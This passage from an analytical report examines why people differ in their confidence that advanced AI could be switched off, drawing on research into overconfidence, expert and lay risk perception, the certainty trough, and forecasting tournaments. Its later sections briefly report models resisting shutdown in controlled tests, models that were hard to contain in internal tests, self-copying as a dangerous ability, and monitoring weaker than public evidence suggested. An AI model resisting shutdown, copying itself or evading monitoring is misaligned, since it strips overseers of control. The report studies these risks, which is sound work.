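| Skill, among people with equal self-ratings | 0.48 | 0.16 |

People who were bad at judging headlines believed more falsehoods about cancer, and how they rated their own skill made practically no difference. In the browsing records, people whose skill was one standard deviation higher were about 7 percentage points less likely to visit an unreliable site, while self-rating had no clear link with visits.

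People who cannot spot false headlines unsurprisingly also believe false statements, since the two tasks are so similar. The study is more useful as a warning about method, because whether people counted as overconfident depended on which question they were asked. Participants ranked themselves 10 places too high on average, but the typical participant underestimated by one how many of the 18 headlines they had judged correctly.

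Self-ratings can still affect what people do. *Thinking without knowing* (Stone, Parker and colleagues, 2023) tested students on blackjack strategy and then had them play. Among players with equal knowledge, the more confident ones placed larger bets and used fewer hints. A second study changed people's confidence experimentally and found similar results, so confidence probably caused the difference. Someone who feels they already understand AI may likewise see no reason to read about how a shutdown could fail. Feeling informed could then help them keep a belief in the off switch that they formed for other reasons.

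### Opponents of genetically modified food

*Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (Fernbach, Light and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of knowledge and overconfidence about a disputed technology. In its first survey, 501 US adults rated from 1 to 7 how much they opposed genetically modified (GM) food and how concerned they were about it, and then rated how well they understood it. They also judged whether 15 statements about science were true or false, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms". Five were about genetics.

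Stronger opponents of GM food did worse on the quiz but thought they understood the subject better. For each extra point of opposition, quiz scores fell by 1.35 on a scale from −45 to 45, and self-ratings rose by 0.26 on a scale from 1 to 7. From the mildest to the most extreme view, that is a drop of about 8 points on the quiz and a rise of about 1.6 on the self-rating. Fernbach and colleagues also calculated the gap between the two measures, but each measure shows a trend by itself, so the objection to subtracting one from the other doesn't affect the finding.

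They also checked other explanations. The results were almost the same when people rated their understanding before giving their opinion, so strong opponents were probably not claiming to understand the subject just to justify an extreme answer. Among opponents, 73% gave food safety or health as their main reason, rather than a moral or environmental objection to which genetics would be irrelevant. The results also held among people with the same level of education. Gene therapy, a medical use of the same technology, produced the same pattern.

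In a second survey of about 1,560 people in the United States, France and Germany, stronger opponents rated their own knowledge higher in all three countries, but their quiz scores were clearly lower only in the United States. An older and larger European survey found lower scores among stronger opponents in 20 of 25 countries, so Fernbach and colleagues are probably right that stronger opponents tend to know less in Europe too.

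The links are weak, though. In the first survey, opposition accounted for about 4% of the variation in quiz scores and 9% of the variation in self-ratings, so plenty of extreme opponents must have done well on the quiz. Most of the questions were about science in general, so a low score doesn't show that someone knew little about the safety of GM food.

Other studies of self-rated knowledge have produced conflicting results. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* reports that people who thought they knew more were more likely to accept that GM food is safe. Hwang and Nam (2020), in *The influence of consumers’ knowledge on their responses to genetically modified foods*, found that consumers who overestimated their knowledge saw more risk. These consumers also tended to have more education and more exposure to negative information about GM food.

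Feeling informed may strengthen people's belief in whatever message they have mostly heard, which would reconcile these results. Stone and colleagues describe earlier research in which well-informed people saw less risk in GM food the more they thought they knew, while badly informed people saw more. The badly informed probably felt they knew about GM food because of media reports, which were mostly negative. If the same is true of AI, people who feel informed because they have read a company's advertising might trust an off switch, while those who feel informed because they have watched films about killer robots might not.

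In 2022, Nicholas Light, Fernbach and others extended the research to seven subjects on which scientists largely agree, and to COVID-19 vaccines and precautions. They found that the people most opposed to the consensus knew the least and thought they knew the most. But when Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues surveyed the British public for *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* (2023), they found that people with the most negative and the most positive attitudes towards science both felt they understood it, though only the most positive were justified in thinking so. In Fernbach and colleagues' surveys, too, people with almost no opposition to GM food rated their understanding a little higher than people with slightly more opposition did.

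### A peak at middling knowledge

In 2008, Nick Allum and others combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found only a small positive correlation between knowing scientific facts and having a favourable attitude to science. The correlation varied more between areas of science than between countries. Its small size suggests that the deficit model is not the whole explanation for people's attitudes. According to that model, people reject what experts say because they lack information, and supplying it will change their minds, so attitudes to science should improve steadily with knowledge.

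A correlation could be small because the relation is curved. In *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing*, Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá (2020) looked for a curve in 84,469 interviews from in and around Europe between 1989 and 2005. People answered 13 factual questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and could say "don't know". They didn't rate their own knowledge, so Francisco and colleagues treated a wrong answer in place of "don't know" as a sign of overconfidence. Wrong answers were most common among people with middling scores, and agreement with several negative statements about science also peaked there. A 2023 journal version by Simone Lackner and others added data from the United States and again found the peak.

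This is the best evidence from outside AI that confidence might peak among people who know a little, but guessing could produce much of the peak in wrong answers. Every question had two possible answers, so someone who knows nothing but guesses every time will get about half right, which puts them in the middle group with six or seven wrong answers. If they admit they don't know instead, they will get none right and none wrong. The middle group is therefore a mixture of people with some knowledge and people who are willing to guess. People at the top of the scale can't have many wrong answers, because someone with 12 right out of 13 can have at most one wrong.

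The peak in negative attitudes depends on how researchers count people with no opinion. Low scorers often gave neutral answers or said they didn't know. When Francisco and colleagues left those answers out, agreement that knowing about science is unimportant in daily life fell in almost a straight line as scores rose. The peak appeared only when they included the neutral answers. Many people who knew very little had no opinion, but those who had one were the most negative.

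A survey about off switches would have the same problem. If most beginners answer "don't know", the share who trust the switch will be lower among beginners than among people who know a little, even if learning makes nobody more trusting. Researchers would have to report the "don't know" answers separately.

### When knowledge drives people apart

Fernbach and colleagues did not find the same pattern for climate change as for GM food. Among the 499 people who answered the climate version of their first survey, those who disagreed most with scientists did only slightly worse on the quiz and rated their understanding about the same as everyone else. Neither difference was distinguishable from chance. Disagreement with scientists was much more strongly related to politics. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 was furthest from the scientific consensus, liberals averaged 1.9 and conservatives 4.2.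 On GM food, liberals and conservatives did not differ noticeably.

A 2012 study by Dan Kahan and others tested 1,540 US adults on science and on their ability to work with numbers. On average, people with higher scores were slightly less worried about climate change, but the trend depended on their values. Concern rose with scores among people with egalitarian, community-minded values and fell among those who favoured hierarchy and individualism, so the two groups differed most at the highest scores.

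In 2017, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff used a long-running national survey of Americans to study views on six scientific topics. People with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided along political or religious lines over stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change. The researchers found little sign of this for nanotechnology or genetically modified food.

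The usual explanation is that knowledgeable people are better at defending what their group already believes. They can find flaws that other people would miss in an unwelcome study. Another possibility is that people who know more science also follow politics more closely, and so know better what their side is supposed to think. Surveys taken at a single time can't easily separate the two explanations. Both apply only when the group has a position on the issue.

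Views on AI have followed party lines less than views on climate change. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to want a guaranteed off switch, though they may be more divided over whether it would work. In the Rutgers survey, the parties differed more on whether to trust AI to act in the public interest, but they had swapped sides in less than two years, so few people can have had a settled partisan view to defend.

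So polarization is probably a poor explanation of why some Americans now trust the off switch and others don't. This could change quickly if a party adopted a position on AI shutdowns. But polarization isn't inevitable, since most scientific questions never split the public this way, and researchers tend to study the ones that are already controversial. The other explanations are still possible, because someone can overlook how hard it is to reach every copy of a model, or feel too well informed to look for problems, without caring about politics.

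### The missing consensus

This research is hard to apply to AI mainly because nobody can say which side is wrong about the off switch. Fernbach and colleagues cite a poll in which 88% of scientists thought GM food safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public, so researchers have a fairly solid basis for treating a strong opponent of GM food as mistaken. They have no such basis for judging views on the off switch, because a member of the public who trusts it agrees with about a third of the AI specialists in Field's survey.

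Kruger and Dunning had a mild version of this problem in their experiment on humour. They needed a correct answer for how funny each joke was, so they asked eight professional comedians. They left out one comedian whose ratings bore almost no relation to the others'. They acknowledged that humour has no uncontroversial standard, and used logic and grammar in the later experiments partly for that reason. Someone who scored the public's views on off switches would also have to choose which experts to count, with much more at stake. If Field's few safety researchers were the standard, most people who trust the switch would look badly informed. The academics and people in industry were too divided to provide a standard.

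The research also doesn't show which way overconfident people would lean on AI safety. People who overrated their knowledge of GM food were more afraid of it than most scientists think is warranted, while people who reject the consensus on climate change are not afraid enough. If badly informed people who think they know a lot end up with extreme views, that applies equally to someone who is certain that we will always be able to unplug an AI and someone who is certain that no safeguard could ever work. There is a hint of this in the March Quinnipiac poll, where the people who claimed to know most about AI gave the strongest answers in both directions.

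Researchers can still measure how trust in the off switch relates to quiz scores and self-ratings, but the relationship will probably be weak. If knowledge mattered as much for off switches as it did for GM food in the first US survey, it would account for about 4% of the variation in people's trust.

The researchers would also need to choose the quiz questions carefully. General questions about electrons and antibiotics, like those in most of these studies, would show very little about people's machine-learning skill or their familiarity with AI safety. Questions about shutdown would be more relevant, and some have definite answers, but they could favour doubters in the same way as two questions in the Future of Life Institute's quiz. A fair quiz would balance alarming facts, such as the failed automatic shutdown at OpenAI, with reassuring ones, such as the safeguard against tampering in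 Control Room.

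## Experts, insiders and lay people as judges of risk

Researchers can compare how experts and lay people judge a danger even when nobody knows which group is right. Psychologists have done this since the 1970s, at first with hazards such as cars, pesticides and nuclear power, and recently with AI. Sociologists have looked more closely at the people who build or manage a technology, and found that those nearest to it are not always the most confident in it.

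### Dread and unfamiliarity

The best-known comparison is *Rating the Risks* (1979), by the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein. Participants ranked 30 activities and technologies by the risk of dying from each one across American society as a whole. They gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a hazard twice as risky would get 20. Measuring perceptions of risk with rating scales in this way is called the psychometric method.

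Three of the groups were lay people from Eugene, Oregon: 40 members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, 30 college students, and 25 members of a business and professional club. The fourth group was 15 people from around the country who assessed risks for a living. The table shows how each group ranked five of the hazards, with 1 as the riskiest.

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Club members | Experts |
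|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' scores closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. Lay people's own estimates of deaths suggest that not knowing how many people died doesn't fully explain this difference. The League members and students thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list, and still rated it the riskiest. They expected a disastrous year to be far worse, and apparently counted that possibility as part of the risk.

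Slovic and colleagues also had people rate hazards on qualities such as how new they were and whether people chose to face them. Many of these ratings were correlated, and the researchers reduced them to two main dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. People dread a hazard when they feel unable to control it, when it could kill many people at once, and when those who bear the risk get little of the benefit. A hazard is unfamiliar when it is new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. Lay people's risk ratings rose strongly with dread, while the experts' ratings were only weakly related to either dimension.

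Advanced AI would presumably score high on both. An off switch is meant to give people control, so someone who trusts the switch has less reason to dread AI. Feeling little dread could also lead people to assume that a switch would work.

AI specialists have to rely on theory, tests and judgement to assess this danger, because they can't use yearly death counts as the experts could for cars. This leaves more room for their attitudes to affect their answers.

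### Doubts about the experts

There were only fifteen experts, and most were not specialists in the hazards they rated. They included a geographer, an economist, a lawyer and a biochemist. A lawyer who assesses risks for a living may know no more about X-rays than a college student.

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg called the idea that experts judge risk purely by objective standards an "urban legend" in *The Allegedly Simple Structure of Experts' Risk Perception* (2002). In his research on nuclear waste, specialists saw much less risk than the public did, but both groups' judgements depended on similar things, including their general attitude to nuclear power.

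In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the existing comparisons and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately. In the more recent studies, the experts also differed from the public in social background, which can itself affect how people see risk. For example, men tend to see less risk than women in many technologies, so a mostly male group of experts may seem reassured by their knowledge when they would have been fairly relaxed without it.

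Experts' judgments of risk may also vary with their employer. In a 1992 survey by Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Slovic, toxicologists in industry saw less danger in chemicals than toxicologists at universities or in government. All of them knew toxicology, so a lack of technical knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference. Working for a chemical company may make people more relaxed about chemicals, or people who are already relaxed about them may be more willing to work for one.

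Expertise can still be useful despite these criticisms. The experts in 1979 were right that motor vehicles killed far more Americans each year than nuclear power.

### AI experts and the public

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, used the psychometric method to compare 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, with 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 statements, chosen at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. The researchers converted the six possible answers on likelihood to a scale from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen). These scores are not probabilities, and neighbouring answers are 40 points apart.

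| In ten years, AI ... | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | +18 |
| is always subordinate to us in working life | −15 | −5 |

On average, the experts thought it somewhat unlikely that people would lose control of AI, while the public thought it somewhat likely. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, compared with about 230 members of the public, but the 42-point gap is still roughly three times what chance typically produces in groups of those sizes.

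The two groups disagreed much less about how bad a loss of control would be. The experts gave it a risk score of 44, well above their average of 19 for all the statements, and the public gave it 57. The experts rated it slightly more negatively than the public did, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

These experts took losing control of AI seriously but didn't expect it within ten years. This gives some support to the idea that people who know more about AI are more confident that humans will stay in charge. It doesn't show that the experts trusted an off switch. Some may have expected AI to remain too weak to need one, since they were also less inclined than the public to expect AI more intelligent than humans. They showed no sign of expecting AI to be especially obedient, and were slightly more doubtful than the public that it would always be subordinate to people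 at work, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Rowe and Wright's objection applies here too. Men made up 78% of the experts but 48% of the public, and the median age was 36.5 for the experts and 51 for the public. Brauner and colleagues found the experts through their own academic networks and conference and publication lists, and encouraged them to pass the invitation on. Just over half of the experts described themselves as well-informed or having basic knowledge, and the rest as experts or recognised authorities.

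In both groups, people who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, although a technology can be both dangerous and useful. The correlation was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts. This suggests that both groups answered partly from a general feeling for or against AI, the experts less so than the public.

In a much larger comparison for the Pew Research Center, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 conferences, some of which covered policy, ethics or social science, so many of the experts may have had no machine-learning skill. The experts' answers represent only those who replied.

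Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Men were more positive than women in both groups, but female experts (36%) were still more positive than men in the general public (22%), so the higher proportion of men among the experts can't explain the whole gap.

Experts' enthusiasm about AI did not bring much more trust in safeguards than the public had. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that 56% of experts and about six in ten of the public worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Most people in both groups had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (53% of experts and 62% of the public), and most also lacked confidence in companies to develop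 and use it responsibly (55% and 59%).

In Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life*, 23% of experts and 14% of the public said they had a great deal or quite a bit of control over whether AI was used in their own lives. More than half of each group wanted more control. These questions were about personal choice, not about whether an AI system could be switched off. Someone who cannot stop an employer from using AI to sort job applications has little control in this sense, even if the employer could turn the program off immediately.

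Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to act responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups had similar views of the government. As with the toxicologists, people's jobs may affect their trust, or their trust may affect which jobs they take. But Field found no clear difference between academics and people in industry in their views on the off switch.

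### Missile guidance and the certainty trough

Comparing "experts" with "the public" treats everyone who works on a technology as one group. *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems, distinguishes among them. It draws on 140 interviews with guidance specialists, military officers and defence officials, who differed in how much they trusted the official figures for how close a missile would land to its target.

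The engineers and scientists who produced the figures had considerable doubts about them. People who were committed to the missile programme but only used the figures, such as officers and officials who planned around them, had the fewest doubts. Outsiders who opposed the programme or favoured a rival weapon had the most. The certainty trough gets its name from a graph of uncertainty against distance from the making of the figures, on which the line dips in the middle.

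A missile's accuracy figure looks like a plain fact to someone who sees only the number, but the people who produced it know which test flights they counted and what they assumed. For example, American missiles flew west across the Pacific in tests, but in a war they would have flown over the Arctic, where slight differences in gravity might push them off course. An article in The New York Review of Books argued that "bias", the distance between the centre of a cluster of missiles and its target, made the predicted accuracy impossible to achieve with any certainty. An officer could use the official figure for years without hearing of this problem, which a guidance engineer would know about.

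Something similar could happen with an off switch. An executive may learn only that the company can halt a model within 35 seconds, while the engineers who built the switch know what that figure leaves out and how often the switch failed in testing.

Opponents have reasons other than ignorance to doubt a technology. Curtis LeMay, who led the US bomber force from 1948 to 1957, thought the first American intercontinental missile would become reliable only after "long and bitter experience in the field", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White vs. LeMay*. He also put missiles last among the bomber force's funding priorities, so they had little chance to get that experience. Since LeMay was in charge of nuclear weapons, his doubts are easier to explain by a commitment to bombers than by ignorance.

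In a later essay, *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) called the certainty trough "schematic". Nobody had measured certainty and distance from the technology on a common scale and plotted the results. The essay also rejected the simpler idea that the people closest to a technology trust it most while ignorant people fear it.

Some people in the debate about AI still defend the simple idea that knowledge reduces fear. In *Are the robots taking over?* (2024), Hilliard and two co-authors argue that people's closeness to AI and knowledge of it shape how they see it, and that a lack of education about its abilities and limits is one of the greatest causes of fear about human extinction. They recommend education, monitoring and assurance to make people more confident. Two of the three work for Holistic AI, a company that sells such assurance. Their paper makes a conceptual argument without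 a survey of its own, and it does not explain why some people who work on the most advanced systems are also afraid.

### Climate modellers

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen tested the certainty trough on another group of makers, scientists who build computer models of the climate. Lahsen interviewed and observed modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with. Modellers were sometimes worse than some users at identifying the shortcomings of their own models. People can't doubt a model because of a flaw they haven't noticed, so some modellers were probably less doubtful than the certainty trough predicts.

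This is plausible for other technologies too. Someone who has spent years building a system may become attached to it, and may compare it mostly with earlier versions, which makes it look good. An atmospheric scientist who works with measurements of real clouds can more easily see where the model gets clouds wrong.

Some modellers do have doubts. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*, "The more you know about models, the less you trust them". MacKenzie would expect this, though Hayhoe and thousands of others still rely on climate models. One remark can't show how common this attitude is, and Lahsen claimed only that modellers are sometimes worse judges.

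Lahsen also found it hard to tell makers from users. Scientists in different places build the parts of a climate model, and a person who writes the code for one part uses the rest. The same problem arises at an AI company, where an engineer who trains a model may rely on monitors and a shutdown system that other teams built. That engineer is a maker of the model but a user of the shutdown system, and may know little about how it could fail. If the certainty trough applies to shutdown systems, the most informed doubts should come from the people who build and test them, who may be a small minority of a company's technical staff.

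### The space shuttle

The space shuttle is a rare case in which engineers and managers gave numerical estimates of risk that could later be checked against events. In January 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight had ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones.

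Feynman found a similar split at a meeting about the shuttle's main engines. Three engineers estimated the chance of failure at around 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. Their manager wrote that it could not be quantified, then gave 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed for a number. Feynman pointed out that if the shuttle as a whole had that failure rate, NASA could launch one every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

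*Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights and the loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*. The table shows what each estimate implied, assuming the same risk on every flight.

| | If the risk was 1 in 100 | If the risk was 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 24 safe flights in a row | 79% | 99.98% |
| Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights | 22% | 0.025% |
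| Expected losses in 135 flights | 1.35 | 0.00135 |

The engineers' figure was much more accurate. The program lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million.

Before the accident, though, the flight record could hardly have settled the argument. Even if the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all be safe, so managers could have learned little from 24 successes. Similarly, a company that has switched off its models 24 times without trouble has good evidence that the switch doesn't fail half the time, but almost none about whether it fails once in 100 attempts or once in 100,000. The evidence for AI is weaker still, because the next model may be more capable than those the company has already switched off.

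Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. NASA may have wanted to appear nearly perfect to keep government funding for the shuttle, or managers may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Only sincere belief would fit the certainty trough, since a manager who exaggerates in public may privately doubt the figure. It is similarly unclear whether the head of an AI company who says its safeguards work sincerely believes it.

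*Challenger* is famous partly because the engineers were right. When engineers worry and nothing goes wrong, usually no commission records who believed what. The case shows that managers can be wrong by a factor of about a thousand, but not how often engineers are the better judges.

### Developers of advanced AI

If AI fits MacKenzie's pattern, the people who build and test the most advanced models should have more doubts about controlling them than the executives and customers who depend on them. Some recent reports suggest they do. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than publicly available ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought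 the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

It is less clear that their managers are confident. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and it does not publicly claim that an off switch is enough, as its account of its own safeguards shows. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe. It is also not obvious that the business leaders whose fears Taylor reported in 2023 were especially confident. The most confident people may be in other groups, such as officials or companies that have built their products on AI, but no survey has asked all these groups the same question.

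In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

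Two people could therefore agree that the risk was low in July 2026 but have quite different levels of confidence in the safeguards. If a system is safe because its abilities are limited, it may become unsafe as those abilities improve, even if the safeguards stay the same.

METR's review also includes a small case in which access to more evidence led to more doubt. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Since an off switch depends on monitoring, someone with only the public evidence could easily trust the switch more than METR would.

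The Axios report is weaker evidence about what insiders in general believe. Axios did not take a random sample of staff, and "many" could mean a large share of the people who work on the strongest models or a few dozen out of thousands. Employees with strong fears about AI have more reason to talk to a journalist than colleagues without them, although those worried about losing their jobs may keep quiet. A person might also think a model is unsafe to release because criminals could misuse it, and still be quite sure that the company could switch it off.

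Jobs in AI safety also attract people who already worry about AI, while loyalty and pay could make other staff more confident. The METR example avoids part of this problem because the same evaluators drew a less favourable conclusion from evidence outsiders had not seen. But it is one group's judgement of one company's monitoring, and METR's staff also chose to work on the dangers of AI.

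## Forecasting studies

Forecasting studies can help show whose confidence in a safety measure is justified, because researchers can record people's predictions and later compare them with what happened. Surveys can show only who is confident.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock started this kind of research in the 1980s. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock had noticed highly respected analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Over the next two decades, 284 experts gave Tetlock predictions about politics and economics. On average, they did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that present trends would continue, and hardly any better in their own specialism than outside it. In tournaments Tetlock helped run in the 2010s, a small share of volunteers, most of them not specialists, were consistently more accurate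 than everyone else. He called them superforecasters.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit where Tetlock is chief scientist, held a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some of the 172 questions were about the next few years, and others were about human extinction by 2100.

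Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams with the same type of participant, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's estimates much.

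The experts may not have been typical of people who know about AI. Many had links with effective altruism, and critics of the AI Impacts survey had objected to funding from the same movement. A different set of AI experts might have made forecasts closer to those of the superforecasters.

### How accurate they were

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that happened.

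| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI progress surprised both groups but surprised the experts less. This is some evidence that knowing about AI helps people predict its progress. The four results are not independent tests, though, because anyone who misjudged the general pace of progress would have done badly on all of them.

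The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, and the experts' overestimate was about twice as large.

In all these cases the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. This made their forecasts more accurate when a technology stalled but less accurate when AI advanced quickly. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

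A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants. Knowledge or forecasting skill clearly helped, though the participants had probably also spent far more time on their answers. Even so, typical superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

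More recent results also favour AI experts' forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it less, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd argues that AI may arrive sooner than most people think, which could have influenced the choice of forecasts to discuss, but the errors in mathematics are too large for that choice to explain.

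These mistakes affect how one should read answers about off switches. Someone who expects slow progress will picture a fairly weak system when asked whether people could turn off a future AI. Their confidence may be reasonable for that system but too high for the one that is eventually built.

### Why accuracy does not settle the argument about catastrophe

The tournament gives some evidence that people who know more about AI predict it better. This is a reason to trust their estimates of catastrophe only if people who are good at predicting the next three years are also good at predicting the rest of the century.

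The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the short-run questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy and the long-run estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore gives no reason to favor the estimates of either the worried or the unworried participants.

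Despite this result, skill at short-run forecasting may still help people judge the risk of catastrophe. Only 38 questions had answers, few of them were about AI, and nearly everyone in the tournament was a good forecaster, which makes any correlation harder to detect. More questions will have answers in 2030, and a link may appear then.

Waiting until 2100 would do little to show whether the superforecasters or the experts were right. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving AI, and the experts gave it 97%. If humanity survives, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 99.62 ÷ 97 ≈ 1.03. If it does not, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Researchers who want to know which group is right therefore have to ask about more frequent events.

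### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The tournament did not show why discussion had changed so few minds. Participants might have misunderstood each other or not tried hard enough. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller project that tested these explanations in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical about the danger from AI and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, referred by people in the effective altruism community, including some at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

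The sceptics and the concerned participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. For eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group learned to summarize the other's arguments well.

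The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but not necessarily because of the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

So misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. The groups did not disagree about whether powerful AI was coming either. Asked about AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance of it by 2100 and the median concerned participant 88%. They disagreed about what would follow:

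- how long AI would take to go from that level to far beyond human abilities
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

The median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The groups were closer on long-term risk. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI, such as a collapse in population or well-being, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance.

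The last point on the list is about safeguards in the broadest sense. Some people may be sceptical because they expect people to notice trouble and deal with it, which is close to believing the first two premises about the off switch. Others may be sceptical because they think extinction is physically hard to bring about, and have no opinion on switches. The sceptics still took the risk seriously, and one remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

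Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the median pair's disagreement by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

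The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would make them more worried. The concerned group gave theory more weight. They started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been bad for others, as it was for large mammals on most continents, while the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly.

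This helps to explain why two people with the same knowledge can differ in their confidence in an off switch. Both may understand instrumental convergence, but one may give it little weight until a model resists being switched off. Models have since done so in some controlled tests. A sceptic could reasonably reply that those models could not have survived outside the test, which is why the crux also included models copying themselves.

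With 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, the project can't show how common either view is among experts or forecasters.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

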